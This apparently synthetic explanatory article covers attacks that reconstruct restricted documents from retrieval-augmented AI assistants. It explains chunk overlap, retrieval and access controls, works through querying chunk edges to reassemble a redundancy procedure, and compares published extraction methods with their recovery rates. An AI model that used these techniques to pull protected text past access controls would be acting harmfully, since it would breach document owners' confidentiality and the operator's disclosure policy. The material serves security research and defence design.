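# Reconstructing restricted documents from a retrieval-augmented AI system, and how far access controls and query limits prevent it

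## How a document can be queried without being readable

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design in which a system searches a store of documents, called its knowledge base, and then gives what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace the design to a 2020 paper from Facebook's AI research team. Organisations now use RAG to let people ask questions about staff handbooks, medical notes, contracts and product manuals. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), nearly every company that deploys a language model uses RAG, because the answers are based on documents and can include information newer than the model's training data.

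People who query a retrieval-augmented system often have no right to open the documents it draws on. An employee might ask an assistant about redundancy pay without having access to the personnel department's files. The employee sees only the answers, but the model writes them from passages of the original text, so someone who asks enough questions may be able to collect those passages. Repeated querying for this purpose is called an extraction attack, and joining the passages, in order, into the original document is called reconstruction.

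### From a policy to an answer

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of privacy risks in RAG, divide the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. An invented personnel policy of four sentences is enough to follow it through:

1. Employees receive 25 days of paid leave a year.
2. On redundancy, an employee receives two weeks' pay for each year of service.
3. A manager may double that sum if a legal claim looks likely.
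4. The doubled offer expires after ten days.

During indexing, software splits each document into chunks, the passages that the system will index and retrieve. One reason is that embedding models limit the length of their input. An example model in Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search, a commercial search service, accepts at most 8,191 tokens, or about 6,000 words (a token is roughly four characters of English). The other reason is search quality. A chunk that is too large obscures its main point, as Mu and colleagues explain, while one that is too small breaks up the meaning.

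Neighbouring chunks usually share some text, known as overlap, so that a sentence close to a cut keeps its context. Microsoft suggests starting with chunks of 512 tokens and an overlap of 128. In its worked example, a NASA e-book about the Earth at night yields 85 chunks of about 2,000 characters without overlap, and 113 with an overlap of up to 500 characters. The personnel policy is far shorter, so suppose that each chunk holds two sentences and overlaps the next by one. Chunk A then contains sentences 1 and 2, chunk B sentences 2 and 3, and chunk C sentences 3 and 4. An attacker can use the repeated sentences to work out which chunks belong side by side.

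An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores the embeddings in a database, each linked to the text of its chunk.

Now an employee asks what the firm pays on redundancy. The system turns the question into an embedding too, and compares it with those of the chunks. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding q and a chunk with embedding c, it is

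cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ × ‖c‖)

The upper part multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The lower part divides by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, so that only their directions count. The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the two texts. Suppose chunk B scores 0.81, chunk A 0.66 and chunk C 0.58. Top-k retrieval returns the k most similar chunks, so with k set to 2 the system fetches B and A. Many systems then use a second model to re-rank the candidates. Some also exclude any chunk that scores below a minimum, called a similarity threshold, even if it is among the top k. A threshold of 0.7 would leave only chunk B.

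In the generation stage, the system puts the text of the retrieved chunks into the model's prompt alongside the question. The model will probably answer that the firm pays two weeks' wages for each year of service. But chunk B also contains the sentence about doubling the sum, and nothing in the basic design stops the model from repeating it if the employee asks. A second question, about deadlines for accepting an offer, would bring in chunk C. The two questions would then have put the whole policy into the model's prompts without the employee opening the file.

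A file's permissions do not by themselves restrict the search, because the search runs on a copy. Microsoft's indexer for SharePoint, its document-sharing product, reads documents with the application's own permissions, regardless of who later asks the questions. An administrator can have the indexer also copy each document's access list into the index, and have the search apply it. Without that step, the system has what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes as "a search that does not know who is asking", and users can query documents they are not allowed to open.

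### Three meanings of "restricted"

Whether the employee's two questions exposed a fault depends on what the firm meant by restricting the policy. It could have meant any of three things, and each needs a different control.

The firm may want a document to be query-only, so that every employee may ask the assistant about it but none may open it. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular purpose, can work this way. A builder can attach up to 20 files for other people to ask the GPT about, and OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* suggests handbooks and internal content. Similarly, a publisher that sells access to a licensed database through a chatbot lets subscribers query the database but not copy it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such material protected knowledge, meaning content that may support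 an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy permits.

A permission check cannot enforce a policy of that kind. The check compares the user's identity with the label on a chunk to determine whether the chunk may go to the model. For a query-only document, the correct result is always to allow it, because the assistant needs the text to answer a legitimate question. More accurate labels or an earlier check would not change this. Withholding chunk B would prevent the employee from finding out about redundancy pay, but supplying it gives the model the words that the employee is not supposed to receive. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, a survey of 118 papers on RAG defences, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a system with no unauthorised retrieval may still reveal its contents to authorised users.

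The operator therefore has to protect query-only documents by controlling what leaves the system. It can restrict how closely an answer follows its source, cap the number of queries, or watch for patterns of questions that look like attempts to extract a document. It can also set a disclosure budget, which caps how much of a document one user may receive in total.

Query-only files have leaked since at least November 2023. Within days of the launch of custom GPTs that month, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs could be leaking your sensitive data* (2023) that users could get a builder's files by asking for them. OpenAI then began to warn builders that "Conversations with your GPT may include file contents". Part of that problem was a tool that let users download whole files, which is a simpler failure than reconstruction from chunks. But *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen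 et al., 2025) cites studies in which adversarial prompts made GPTs leak file contents in conversation.

Some documents may not need to be query-only. Microsoft generally takes the opposite approach with encrypted documents in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant. Those documents carry one right to view the text and another, EXTRACT, to copy it. If a user can view a document but lacks the EXTRACT right, Copilot will not summarise it and provides a link instead. The user therefore gets less from Copilot than from opening the file. A query-only assistant gives users more than they could get from the file, which they cannot open, so it has to release some of the text while withholding the rest.

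"Restricted" can also describe a shared index, where one search covers everybody's documents but each user may read only some of them. The firm wants personnel managers to be able to read the redundancy policy and warehouse staff to get nothing from it, whether as a file or as an answer. A permission check is the right control for this. Microsoft's Azure AI Search, for example, can compare the user's identity with the permissions in the index and drop any documents that user may not read, provided each chunk carries its document's permissions. If the check works, a warehouse worker can send any number of queries without receiving any of the policy. A personnel manager could reconstruct it but has no reason to, since managers can open the file.

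The permission check has to cover everyone who will see the answer. Channel Agent, an assistant in Microsoft Teams, checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of the other people in the channel, so Microsoft warns that it may summarise items that some members cannot open. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a system should check the permissions of all the users involved before it gives any text to the model. It also points out that honest and malicious prompts can be identical, so a system cannot rely on their wording to tell them apart.

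In the remaining case, passages in the same document carry different permissions. Suppose that sentences 1 and 2 of the policy are for all staff, and sentences 3 and 4 are for managers only. Any single permission for the whole file would then be wrong. Labeling each chunk is better, but chunk B contains one sentence of each kind. If the firm labels it for all staff, the managers' discretion leaks. If the firm labels it for managers, other staff can get the answer on redundancy pay only if sentence 2 also happens to be in chunk A. The intended control is to split the document along its permission boundaries and check each piece separately, or to remove the restricted passages before they can reach an answer. Existing tools are often too coarse for this. *Permit* (2026), a paper on applying permissions while a model writes, notes that access control in RAG typically acts only on documents or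 fields.

A real system may combine these arrangements. For example, an employee's searches might cover only documents about employment, which the employee can query but not open. The permission check determines which documents the employee can try to extract, and how much the employee gets depends on the controls on answers.

### Who the attacker is

The attacker in what follows has an ordinary account, can send many queries, and sees only the answers, which security researchers call black-box access. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has no information about the embedding model, the language model, or the size, subject and structure of the knowledge base. This attacker assumes only that the system retrieves text before answering, and that the answer may repeat or paraphrase that text. The attacker therefore cannot tell what share of the knowledge base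 has not yet been recovered.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, describe the attack as a series of queries whose answers the attacker combines. Each query has an information part, which determines which chunks the system retrieves, and a command part, which asks the model to repeat them. The attacker may want particular material, such as the redundancy policy (a targeted attack), or the whole knowledge base (an untargeted attack). An adaptive attacker uses earlier answers to choose each new query, as the employee did in moving from redundancy pay to deadlines.

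This attacker is realistic, but most published defences have not been tested against it. Of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues examined, only 16 modelled an authorised user, and only 11 let the attacker send several queries and adapt them to the replies. In 51 studies the attacker had a single query. Of the 56 papers on defences that Xu and colleagues examined, only two dealt with aggregate effects across many queries. A vendor's claim that its product "prevents extraction" may therefore rest on tests that allowed only one query.

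An attacker with an ordinary account cannot add documents, change settings or read the database. Someone who can read the stored embeddings can instead use embedding inversion, in which a trained model turns the numbers back into text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites work from 2023 showing that most of a text can be recovered from its embedding, and concludes that anyone who can read the vector store can read the documents. Results vary with the material, however. Liu and colleagues discuss an experiment on clinical notes in which a standard inversion model recovered almost nothing. Remedies for inversion, such as encrypting the embeddings, protect the database but do not stop the assistant from quoting a passage to a user.

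### Wording, facts and existence

An attacker learns the most from a restricted document by obtaining its exact wording, which reconstruction in the strict sense requires. An attacker can also learn the facts without the wording. An employee who learns that managers can double a redundancy payment has the valuable part of sentence 3, however the assistant words it. Most of the attacks that Coşğun and colleagues compare try to obtain passages verbatim or nearly so, but two collect the meaning of the answers instead.

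A control that protects a document's wording may still expose its facts. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed every long run of copied words from a model's answers. An attacker with three adaptive queries still recovered close to half of the facts the researchers had marked as hidden.

The attacker may learn only that a document exists. Researchers call this kind of attack membership inference. For RAG, Bodea and colleagues define it as working out whether a particular item is in the knowledge base. Even a refusal can reveal this. If an employee asks about the closure of the Leeds office and the assistant replies that it cannot discuss the closure plan, the employee learns that there is a plan.

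How much each kind of disclosure matters depends on the document. A publisher of a licensed reference work is harmed mainly by disclosure of the wording, since subscribers pay to learn the facts. In the redundancy policy, the firm wants to keep the facts about managers' discretion secret, and a paraphrase reveals them just as a quotation would. A file on an investigation into a named employee may cause harm as soon as a colleague learns that it exists.

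## How separate answers are joined back into a document

An attacker who wants the wording of a restricted document must get the system to retrieve every chunk, and must then put the chunks in order. Only retrieval uses queries, because the attacker can order the chunks afterwards on a private computer, where the operator cannot see it happen.

### The loop

The attack can begin with a question about almost anything. The system retrieves the chunks most similar to the question, and if the model repeats them, the attacker has the first pieces of text. The attacker's software saves any new pieces, uses the saved text to write the next query, and sends it. The software repeats this until new queries stop producing new chunks or the attacker runs out of money, time or permitted queries.

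The information part of a query might be a sentence about redundancy appeals, which retrieves chunks on that subject. The command part tells the model to copy the retrieved text and often to mark where each chunk begins and ends, so that software can separate them.

An attacker can improve a query's command or its information part without changing the other. The attack in *Feedback-Guided Extraction of Knowledge Base from Retrieval-Augmented LLM Applications* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is designed to work with any command that succeeds. The attack in *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) keeps several commands and tries the next whenever a reply contains no chunks. An attacker can reuse a command that works, but the information part has to change with every query, and the published attacks differ mainly in how they choose it.

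A basic RAG system computes one embedding for the whole message, including the command, so repeating the same command makes the embeddings of all the attacker's queries somewhat similar. Coşğun and colleagues' software therefore composes each query without the command and adds the command only when sending the query.

Removing duplicates is hard because a model does not always repeat a chunk in the same way. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4 returned a medical record almost word for word but changed "5 month old" to "5-month-old" and "mucous" to "mucus". An exact comparison would treat the altered copy as a new chunk, and the attacker would waste queries following it up. Coşğun and colleagues compare each new piece with the saved ones by exact text, by embedding, and by the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. A test that accepts too weak a resemblance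 may discard a neighbouring chunk as a copy, because neighbouring chunks share text where they overlap.

### Four chunks of a redundancy procedure

Suppose that the firm also has a redundancy procedure, which employees may ask about but not open. The system holds it as four chunks, and each begins with the last few words of the one before. (Real chunks and overlaps are much longer.)

1. The firm tells staff of a planned redundancy in writing. The letter gives the reason and names a meeting date.
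2. names a meeting date. At the meeting, the manager explains the scoring and hands over the employee's own marks.
3. the employee's own marks. Anyone who disputes them has five days to appeal to the personnel director.
4. appeal to the personnel director. The director's decision is final, and payment follows within thirty days.

The attacker does not see the numbers. The system returns the two most similar chunks for each query, and the model repeats both.

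| Information part of the query | Chunks returned | New to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A question about challenging a planned redundancy | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| The closing words of chunk 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| The opening words of chunk 3 | 3 and 2 | 2 |

The second and third queries work because the words at a chunk's edge also appear in its neighbour. A query of "appeal to the personnel director" resembles both chunk 3, which ends with those words, and chunk 4, which begins with them. If the system had returned only one chunk per query, it might have returned chunk 3 again, and the attacker would have gained nothing.

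The attacker orders the chunks by matching the end of each one to the start of another. Chunk 1 ends with the words that open chunk 2, and similar overlaps link chunk 2 to chunk 3 and chunk 3 to chunk 4. The attacker then deletes one copy of each repeated phrase, which leaves the procedure as the firm wrote it.

Now suppose that the third query had failed. The attacker would have chunk 1 on its own, and chunks 3 and 4 joined together. Chunk 1 ends with "names a meeting date", but no saved piece begins with those words. Chunk 3 begins with "the employee's own marks", but no saved piece ends with those words. These unmatched phrases show that a passage is missing between the two pieces. They are also the first and last words of that passage, so the attacker can use them as the next query. They don't show how long the passage is, because they would be the same whether one chunk or ten were missing.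 An unmatched phrase also doesn't always mean a gap. The opening words of chunk 1 have no match because the document starts there.

Edge matching can also go wrong. If every page carries the same confidentiality notice, many chunks may begin or end with the same words, and several orders will seem to fit. Long overlaps, such as those of up to 300 words in Jiang and colleagues' test systems, make an accidental match unlikely. The comparison also has to allow for the small changes that models make to spelling and punctuation.

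None of the attacks described below has been tested on how well matched edges restore the order of a document. Jiang and colleagues use the edges to find neighbouring chunks, and count how many chunks they recover. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, come closest to the joining step. (They are a different team from the one behind the 2026 benchmark.) They remove duplicate chunks, put the rest end to end, and calculate

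reconstruction rate = total length of the distinct chunks ÷ length of the original text

This figure would be the same if the chunks were in the wrong order, and it counts overlapping text twice. In their attack on a custom GPT holding the Harry Potter novels, the order came from the GPT's output, which listed the retrieved chunks in sequence. Still, matching edges is a simple operation on text the attacker already has, so defenders should assume that it works wherever overlaps are long and the model copies accurately.

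### Fixed questions and embedding-guided search

The earliest attacks, from 2024, did not adapt their queries. Qi and colleagues sent 230 long questions from WikiQA, a public collection, to systems whose knowledge base consisted of 1,165 new Wikipedia articles. They deliberately chose old questions so that few would concern anything in the articles. The questions retrieved text anyway, since top-k retrieval returns the k nearest chunks even when none is near. A similarity threshold would have excluded the poorer matches. Di Maio and colleagues describe another attack from that year as using passages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead of questions.

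An attacker who uses a fixed list of questions doesn't need to know anything about the target. But the questions don't change in response to the replies, so many of them retrieve chunks the attacker already has, and subjects missing from the list may never come up. Qi and colleagues avoided part of this problem in their attack on custom GPTs by having each GPT write questions about its own subject.

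*Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) introduced a search that uses the chunks already obtained to choose new queries. The software calculates an embedding unlike those of the chunks it has, then adjusts the words of a query until the query's embedding is close to that target. It also tries to keep the embedding stable when it adds the command part, which deals with the interference described above.

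To aim in this way, the attacker must know which embedding model the system uses, because a different model would place the same words elsewhere. An employee with an ordinary account would not normally know this. Di Maio and colleagues tested a version that works without this knowledge, and it reached a smaller share of each of their three test knowledge bases. But they also changed the language model that wrote the answers, so the missing knowledge may not explain the whole drop. The original version took 15 to 19 minutes on average to compose one query, compared with 11 to 15 seconds for Di Maio and colleagues' own method.

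### Following the text

CopyBreakRAG, which Jiang and colleagues first called RAG-Thief, is the attack most like the worked example. It keeps a list of all the chunks it has obtained and a shorter list of those it has not yet followed up. It takes a chunk from the shorter list and builds queries from the text at both edges. A second language model, which the attacker controls, then writes several guesses at the text before and after the chunk, and the attack uses those as queries too.

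These guesses can be wrong and still retrieve the right chunk. Suppose the attacker holds only chunk 3, about disputing marks. A model asked to write the preceding passage might invent an email in which a manager sends out the scores. The real procedure uses a meeting instead, but both passages are about a manager giving an employee a score. The invented passage may therefore be similar enough to retrieve chunk 2, in which case the system supplies the true wording.

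Following a text in both directions eventually uses up the material around it, so CopyBreakRAG jumps to a new subject from time to time. It generates a random passage, compares it with everything obtained so far, and generates another if it is too similar. When Jiang and colleagues fixed the total at 200 queries and used a larger share of them for jumps, they recovered less of a Harry Potter novel, because each jump replaced a query that could have followed the story.

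The attacker needs no prior knowledge, though knowing the subject helps. An attacker who knows that a knowledge base holds medical consultations can have the second model continue each chunk as a doctor would.

The method gets stuck when its guesses lead to topics outside the knowledge base. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical support assistant that attributes a fault to another piece of software. The attacker then asks about that software, which the knowledge base does not cover. The method can also run out of chunks to follow. In one test by Coşğun and colleagues on a collection of biomedical texts, it stopped by itself after 350 of the 2,000 queries it was allowed.

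A more capable second model may not prevent the drift. Jiang and colleagues found that larger models recovered slightly more chunks, but Yao and colleagues found that the attack worked better when they replaced their usual model with a small open one. They suggest that a model drifts less when it is less able to invent content. The two teams used different models and documents, so it is still unclear whether a more capable model helps.

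### Following the subjects

A second group of attacks follows topics instead of sentences. Di Maio and colleagues' method uses anchors, which are words or short phrases that name the topics of the chunks recovered so far. It starts with one common word. A second language model writes a passage around a few anchors, the attack sends that passage with a command, and the same model picks new anchors from any new chunks. For example, the model might pick "appeal" and "personnel director" from chunk 3.

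Every anchor has a relevance score, and the attack is more likely to use those with high scores. When a query brings back a duplicate, anchors connected with that duplicate lose part of their score:

new score = old score − penalty

The penalty is between 0 and 1, and it increases with how closely the anchor matches the duplicate relative to the other anchors. A new anchor starts with the highest score any anchor has at that point, so anchors found late, when most queries are producing duplicates, start with low scores. The attack ends when every score reaches zero.

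This attacker doesn't need to know anything about the target's subject or models, but must be able to send many queries. When allowed to run until it stopped by itself, the attack took between 4,305 and 9,805 rounds against knowledge bases of only 1,000 chunks, and a round could include more than one message. The scoring also makes it harder to recover one complete document. If queries about redundancy keep returning chunks 1, 3 and 4, the anchor "redundancy" loses its score and the attack moves to other subjects while chunk 2 is still missing. Yao and colleagues observed a different weakness in IKEA, a related method that sends ordinary-looking questions. It tended to keep returning to a few topics it had already found.

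Their own attack, RAGCrawler, is designed to avoid both drifting and circling by recording what it has extracted in a knowledge graph, a network in which the points are things and the links are relations between them. After each answer, a second language model extracts the facts and adds them to the graph. The software then looks for a thing that lacks a relation that similar things have. In the technical support example, the graph contains a fix for a replication fault and for an authentication fault but none for a storage fault, so the next question asks how to fix the storage fault. The missing fact serves the same purpose as a loose end in the text does in the redundancy procedure.

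Yao and colleagues state the attacker's aim as a formula. If D(q) is the set of documents that the system retrieves for a query q, the share of the knowledge base reached after B queries is

coverage = |D(q₁) ∪ D(q₂) ∪ … ∪ D(q_B)| ÷ |knowledge base|

The symbol ∪ means that a document counts once, however many queries retrieve it. An attacker who always picks the query with the largest expected number of new documents will collect, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the documents that the best possible strategy would collect with the same number of queries. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a query never becomes more valuable as the attacker's collection grows.

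A real attacker cannot follow that rule exactly, because the answers do not show which documents the system retrieved. RAGCrawler uses the growth of its graph as an estimate, which the guarantee does not cover. The theorem still suggests that an attacker who makes a good choice at each step can achieve most of what a perfect long-term plan would.

RAGCrawler assumes that the attacker knows a short phrase describing the knowledge base, such as one found on a product page. Without one, it can work out a phrase from the answer to a single harmless question, which reduced coverage by at most seven percentage points in tests on four collections. The attack treats the search as exhausted when every question it can generate resembles one it has already asked. It is poorly suited to recovering exact wording because it asks normal questions, without a command part, and collects facts from normal answers.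 When Coşğun and colleagues tested it, it reached a large share of the documents but recovered at most 1% of them in nearly their original words.

*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, May 2026) tries to estimate how much of the knowledge base each topic takes up. It groups the keywords from recovered chunks by meaning, takes the most central keyword in each group as an anchor, and weights that anchor by the group's size. If a third of the keywords concern pay, the attack's estimate is that pay makes up about a third of the knowledge base.

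This can become a loop. An attack that often asks about pay will receive more text about pay, which raises its estimate for pay and leads to more such questions. Lyu and colleagues add a rule that is meant to reduce the advantage of frequent topics as the attack proceeds. As published, the rule multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the levelling seems to come from the step that afterwards rescales them to add up to 1. ALDEN also combines its leading anchor with others chosen to be as far apart in meaning as possible. It then scores each candidate question:

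score = estimated weight of its topics × (1 − greatest overlap with the topics of any earlier question)

A question therefore needs both a common topic and some novelty to score well.

ALDEN can start from topics the attacker cares about, or from random ones taken from public data such as product reviews. Its estimate depends on the chunks it has recovered, so a topic that none of them mentions has no keywords and therefore no weight. The attack will find such a topic only if a query about something else happens to retrieve a chunk that mentions it.

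### Altering recovered text

SNAPRAG, by Coşğun and colleagues, turns a recovered chunk into new queries without a second language model. It makes altered copies of the chunk by replacing some of its tokens, choosing replacements that move the embedding away from those of the original chunk and of earlier queries made from it. A lightly altered copy is likely to retrieve chunks on related subjects, while a heavily altered one may reach a distant part of the knowledge base. The attack sends the most heavily altered copies first, and sends the unaltered chunk only when it has nothing else left to send.

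SNAPRAG's approach resembles the search by Cohen and colleagues, but it does its calculations with the attacker's own embedding model, so the attacker does not need to know the target's. This can work only if the two models rate broadly the same texts as alike. In tests on five systems, all with embedding models different from the attacker's, the ratings were similar enough for the attack to recover more than two-thirds of each knowledge base.

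SNAPRAG moves away from what it has already found, but it cannot tell what else the knowledge base contains. If an altered copy is about a subject that the knowledge base does not cover, the system returns whatever is nearest, which is often a duplicate. The altered copies can also look odd, because they are passages with words swapped to change a number and do not have to make sense to a reader. RAGCrawler instead writes questions that an ordinary user might ask.

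Most of these methods are designed to reach as much of the knowledge base as possible. For an attacker who wants one particular document, CopyBreakRAG's edge queries are the most suitable, because they start from one piece of the document and are meant to retrieve the next. An attacker could also combine the two, using a broad method to find the document and edge queries to complete it.

None of the methods can measure how much text remains, so each needs some other reason to stop.

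| Method | What the attacker must know | Second language model | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lists, as in Qi and colleagues | Nothing | No | The list runs out |
| Cohen and colleagues | The target's embedding model | No | After a set number of queries |
| CopyBreakRAG (Jiang and colleagues) | Nothing, though the subject helps | Yes | No chunk is left to follow, or after a set number of queries |
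| Anchors (Di Maio and colleagues) | Nothing | Yes | Every anchor's score is zero |
| RAGCrawler (Yao and colleagues) | A phrase describing the subject, or the answer to one test question | Yes | New questions only repeat old ones, or the query budget runs out |
| ALDEN (Lyu and colleagues) | Nothing, though it can use chosen topics | Yes | After a set number of queries (250 in tests) |
| SNAPRAG (Coşğun and colleagues) | Nothing | No | No unsent query is left, or the query budget runs out |

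### Continuous prose and separate records

Methods that follow the text work best when each passage leads to the next. A procedure that mentions a meeting will probably go on to describe it, and a scene in a novel continues with the same characters in the same place. In a file of patient records, an attacker can guess how a record of one patient's cough might continue, but the record contains no clue about which patient comes next.

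The experiments partly support the idea that continuous text is easier to recover. In their own test systems, Jiang and colleagues recovered a smaller share of medical consultations and company emails than of a Harry Potter novel, and they attribute the difference to the novel's continuity. But Harry Potter was probably in their second language model's training data, so the model may have reproduced passages it was trained on, which it could not do with a company's private report. When they repeated the attack on custom GPTs, they recovered slightly more of the medical consultations than of the novel (77% against 71%), which continuity cannot explain.

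Qi and colleagues found a much larger gap. With 100 questions, they recovered about 42% of a Harry Potter book but only 3% of a Wikipedia collection. However, the collection was about 20 times as long as the book, and the attacker knew what the book was about but not what the articles covered, so the comparison is weak evidence about continuity.

Separate records are not necessarily safer, because if each one fits into a single chunk, one successful query discloses the whole record and leaves the attacker nothing to put in order. Methods that follow subjects can find records even when there is no continuity between them. Di Maio and colleagues attacked three systems and recovered the most from the one that held conversations between patients and doctors, each stored as one chunk.

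### When chunks do not overlap

If chunks don't overlap, the attacker has no repeated words to use for retrieving a neighbouring chunk and working out where it belongs. The attacker can still retrieve neighbours by guessing how the text continues, as in the example of the invented email, because this relies on similar meaning rather than shared words. Jiang and colleagues added guessed continuations to CopyBreakRAG for this reason.

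If the firm had cut its redundancy procedure into chunks without repeating any words, the attacker would have to work out their order from the content. Chunk 3 would begin "Anyone who disputes them", which must follow a passage about something an employee could dispute. Chunk 4 would begin "The director's decision is final", so it belongs after the appeal to the director. A chunk that stops in the middle of a sentence is even easier to place, since only one other chunk is likely to complete it. A language model could sort the chunks of a long document this way, but it would be judging which order makes sense, whereas matching repeated words at the edges of chunks comes close to proving the order.

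Errors are also harder to detect when chunks do not overlap. Qi and colleagues noticed that when a retrieved chunk broke off in mid-sentence, models tended to make up a continuation before copying the next chunk, if they copied it at all. An attacker can detect the invented words by comparing the end of one chunk with the start of the chunk that follows it in the document, but only if the two overlap. Otherwise, the invented words may stay in the reconstructed document where the attacker is trying to join the chunks.

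An attacker may be able to put the chunks in order even if no two of them share any text. Contracts and policies often have numbered clauses, and emails and case notes have dates. If the assistant cites the page or section behind each answer, those citations also show where each chunk belongs.

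## How much experiments have recovered

An attacker must obtain chunks before putting them in order, and most experiments measure only how many chunks the attacker obtains. Researchers usually report the chunk recovery rate, which is the share of the knowledge base's chunks that the attacker obtains in nearly original form. They can calculate this rate because they have the original chunks.

### What counts as recovered

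Researchers differ on how close a copy must be. Coşğun and colleagues use ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts contain in the same order. If the original has m words, the copy has n and the shared series has L, then

ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (m + n)

Identical texts score 1. Coşğun and colleagues count a chunk as recovered if its copy scores above 0.5, which is much looser than requiring an exact copy. For example, chunk 3 of the redundancy procedure has 17 words. If the assistant returns only "Anyone who disputes them has five days to appeal", all nine words appear in the original in that order, so the score is 18 ÷ 26, or 0.69. The chunk counts as recovered, although the copy omits who hears the appeal.

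The same test can miss a serious leak. "Staff can challenge their scores within five days by writing to the head of personnel" reveals both the deadline and the person to contact, but it shares only five words with the original in the same order, so it scores 0.31 and does not count.

Jiang and colleagues define the chunk recovery rate without a numerical cut-off and score the accuracy of the copies separately. They count the single-character changes needed to turn a copy into the original and divide by the length of the longer text. On their own test systems, the score was between 0.013 and 0.049, or about one to five changes per 100 characters. Most of the differences were in punctuation.

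Two other measures describe the effort. One is the number of queries the attacker needs to recover half the knowledge base. The other is the number of queries per new chunk:

queries per new chunk = queries sent ÷ distinct chunks recovered

The number of queries needed per document depends on when the attack stops. Early queries recover more new text than late ones, so an attack that stops early can look efficient. In one test by Coşğun and colleagues, SNAPRAG recovered the first 500 of 1,000 scientific documents in 208 queries, or about 0.4 queries per document. It needed another 792 queries to recover the next 469, or about 1.7 per document.

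An attack can fail because the system does not retrieve a chunk, or because the model does not repeat it. Yao and colleagues measure mainly the retrieval. Their coverage figure counts a retrieved document however little of its text the answer contains, unless the model refused to reply. The 2026 benchmark by Qi and colleagues scores the two steps separately:

retrieval score = distinct target items retrieved ÷ all items retrieved, including repeats

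repetition score = average similarity between the retrieved text and the answers

The retrieval score measures how rarely an attack fetches the same thing twice, not how much of the knowledge base it reaches. In the test on scientific documents, SNAPRAG's 1,000 queries fetched ten documents each, or 10,000 in all, counting repeats. The run would score less than 10%, even though it recovered almost the whole collection.

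| Study | Main measure | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Chunk recovery rate | A near-copy, with accuracy scored separately |
| Coşğun and colleagues | Chunk recovery rate | A copy with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Number of distinct chunks | A leaked chunk the attacker did not already have |
| Yao and colleagues | Coverage | A document retrieved for an answer that is not a refusal |
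| Qi and colleagues (2026 benchmark) | Retrieval and repetition scores | New items among those retrieved, and answers close to the retrieved text |

### Attacks that ask for copies

Jiang and colleagues tested CopyBreakRAG, an attack that follows a text from chunk to chunk, on knowledge bases of 100 chunks each. The attack had 200 queries, each returning three chunks. They ran it against three language models, including GPT-4, and gave it no information about the documents. It recovered 60–61% of a set of medical consultations, 61–63% of a set of company emails, and 76–78% of the opening chapters of a Harry Potter novel.

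The 2024 attack that sends unrelated questions recovered only 8–19% under the same conditions. Cohen and colleagues' embedding-guided search recovered 36–46%, but it relied on knowledge of the target's embedding model. When Jiang and colleagues gave CopyBreakRAG the documents' topic, its recovery rose to 62–81%.

At three chunks per query, 200 queries can return 600 chunks, six times the size of the knowledge base. The attack still missed between 22 and 40 of the 100 chunks, presumably because many replies contained chunks it had already recovered. Jiang and colleagues predict that more queries would eventually recover everything, but in their results recovery slowed well before the 200th query.

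Jiang and colleagues also built test applications on two commercial platforms and attacked each with 200 queries. On ByteDance's Coze, the attack recovered 89% of the novel and 83% of the consultations, compared with 71% and 77% on OpenAI's custom GPTs. They suggest that the safety training of OpenAI's models prevented some leakage. These tests are more realistic than those on the researchers' own systems because the companies' retrieval software and safeguards handled the queries.

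Coşğun and colleagues used larger knowledge bases of 1,000 documents each. They compared SNAPRAG, which turns recovered text into new queries by swapping words, with CopyBreakRAG and with Di Maio and colleagues' anchor method.

| Documents | Returned per query | Queries allowed | SNAPRAG | Anchor method | CopyBreakRAG | SNAPRAG's queries for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical passages | 3 | 2,000 | 69.7% | 61.0% | 16.5% | 997 |
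| Wikipedia passages | 5 | 2,000 | 68.5% | 53.2% | 56.2% | 942 |
| Passages on mixed subjects | 5 | 2,000 | 79.3% | 71.6% | 48.7% | 453 |
| Research on COVID-19 | 10 | 1,000 | 92.1% | 51.9% | 84.0% | 219 |
| Scientific documents | 10 | 1,000 | 96.9% | 41.7% | 77.0% | 208 |

CopyBreakRAG's 16.5% comes from the run that stopped on its own after 350 queries. SNAPRAG did best against the two systems that returned ten documents per query. Those systems also used a larger language model and different documents, so the table does not show whether the number of documents returned made the difference. But when Jiang and colleagues changed only the number of chunks returned, recovery was higher with more chunks.

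SNAPRAG recovered fewer new passages with its second 1,000 queries than with its first. The second 1,000 raised the share recovered from 50.2% to 69.7% of the biomedical passages, and from 70.8% to 79.3% of the passages on mixed subjects.

The attack was cheap. Coşğun and colleagues estimated the language-model fees, at October 2026 prices, for the text the target processed while SNAPRAG recovered half of each collection. At the rates for GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model they priced, the total was between $33 and $60. They applied those prices to tests on small models and did not attack GPT-6. An employee attacking their own firm's assistant would not pay these fees, because the firm would be billed. The reported timings add up to between 22 and 27 hours per collection, using one graphics processor for the target and another for the attacker.

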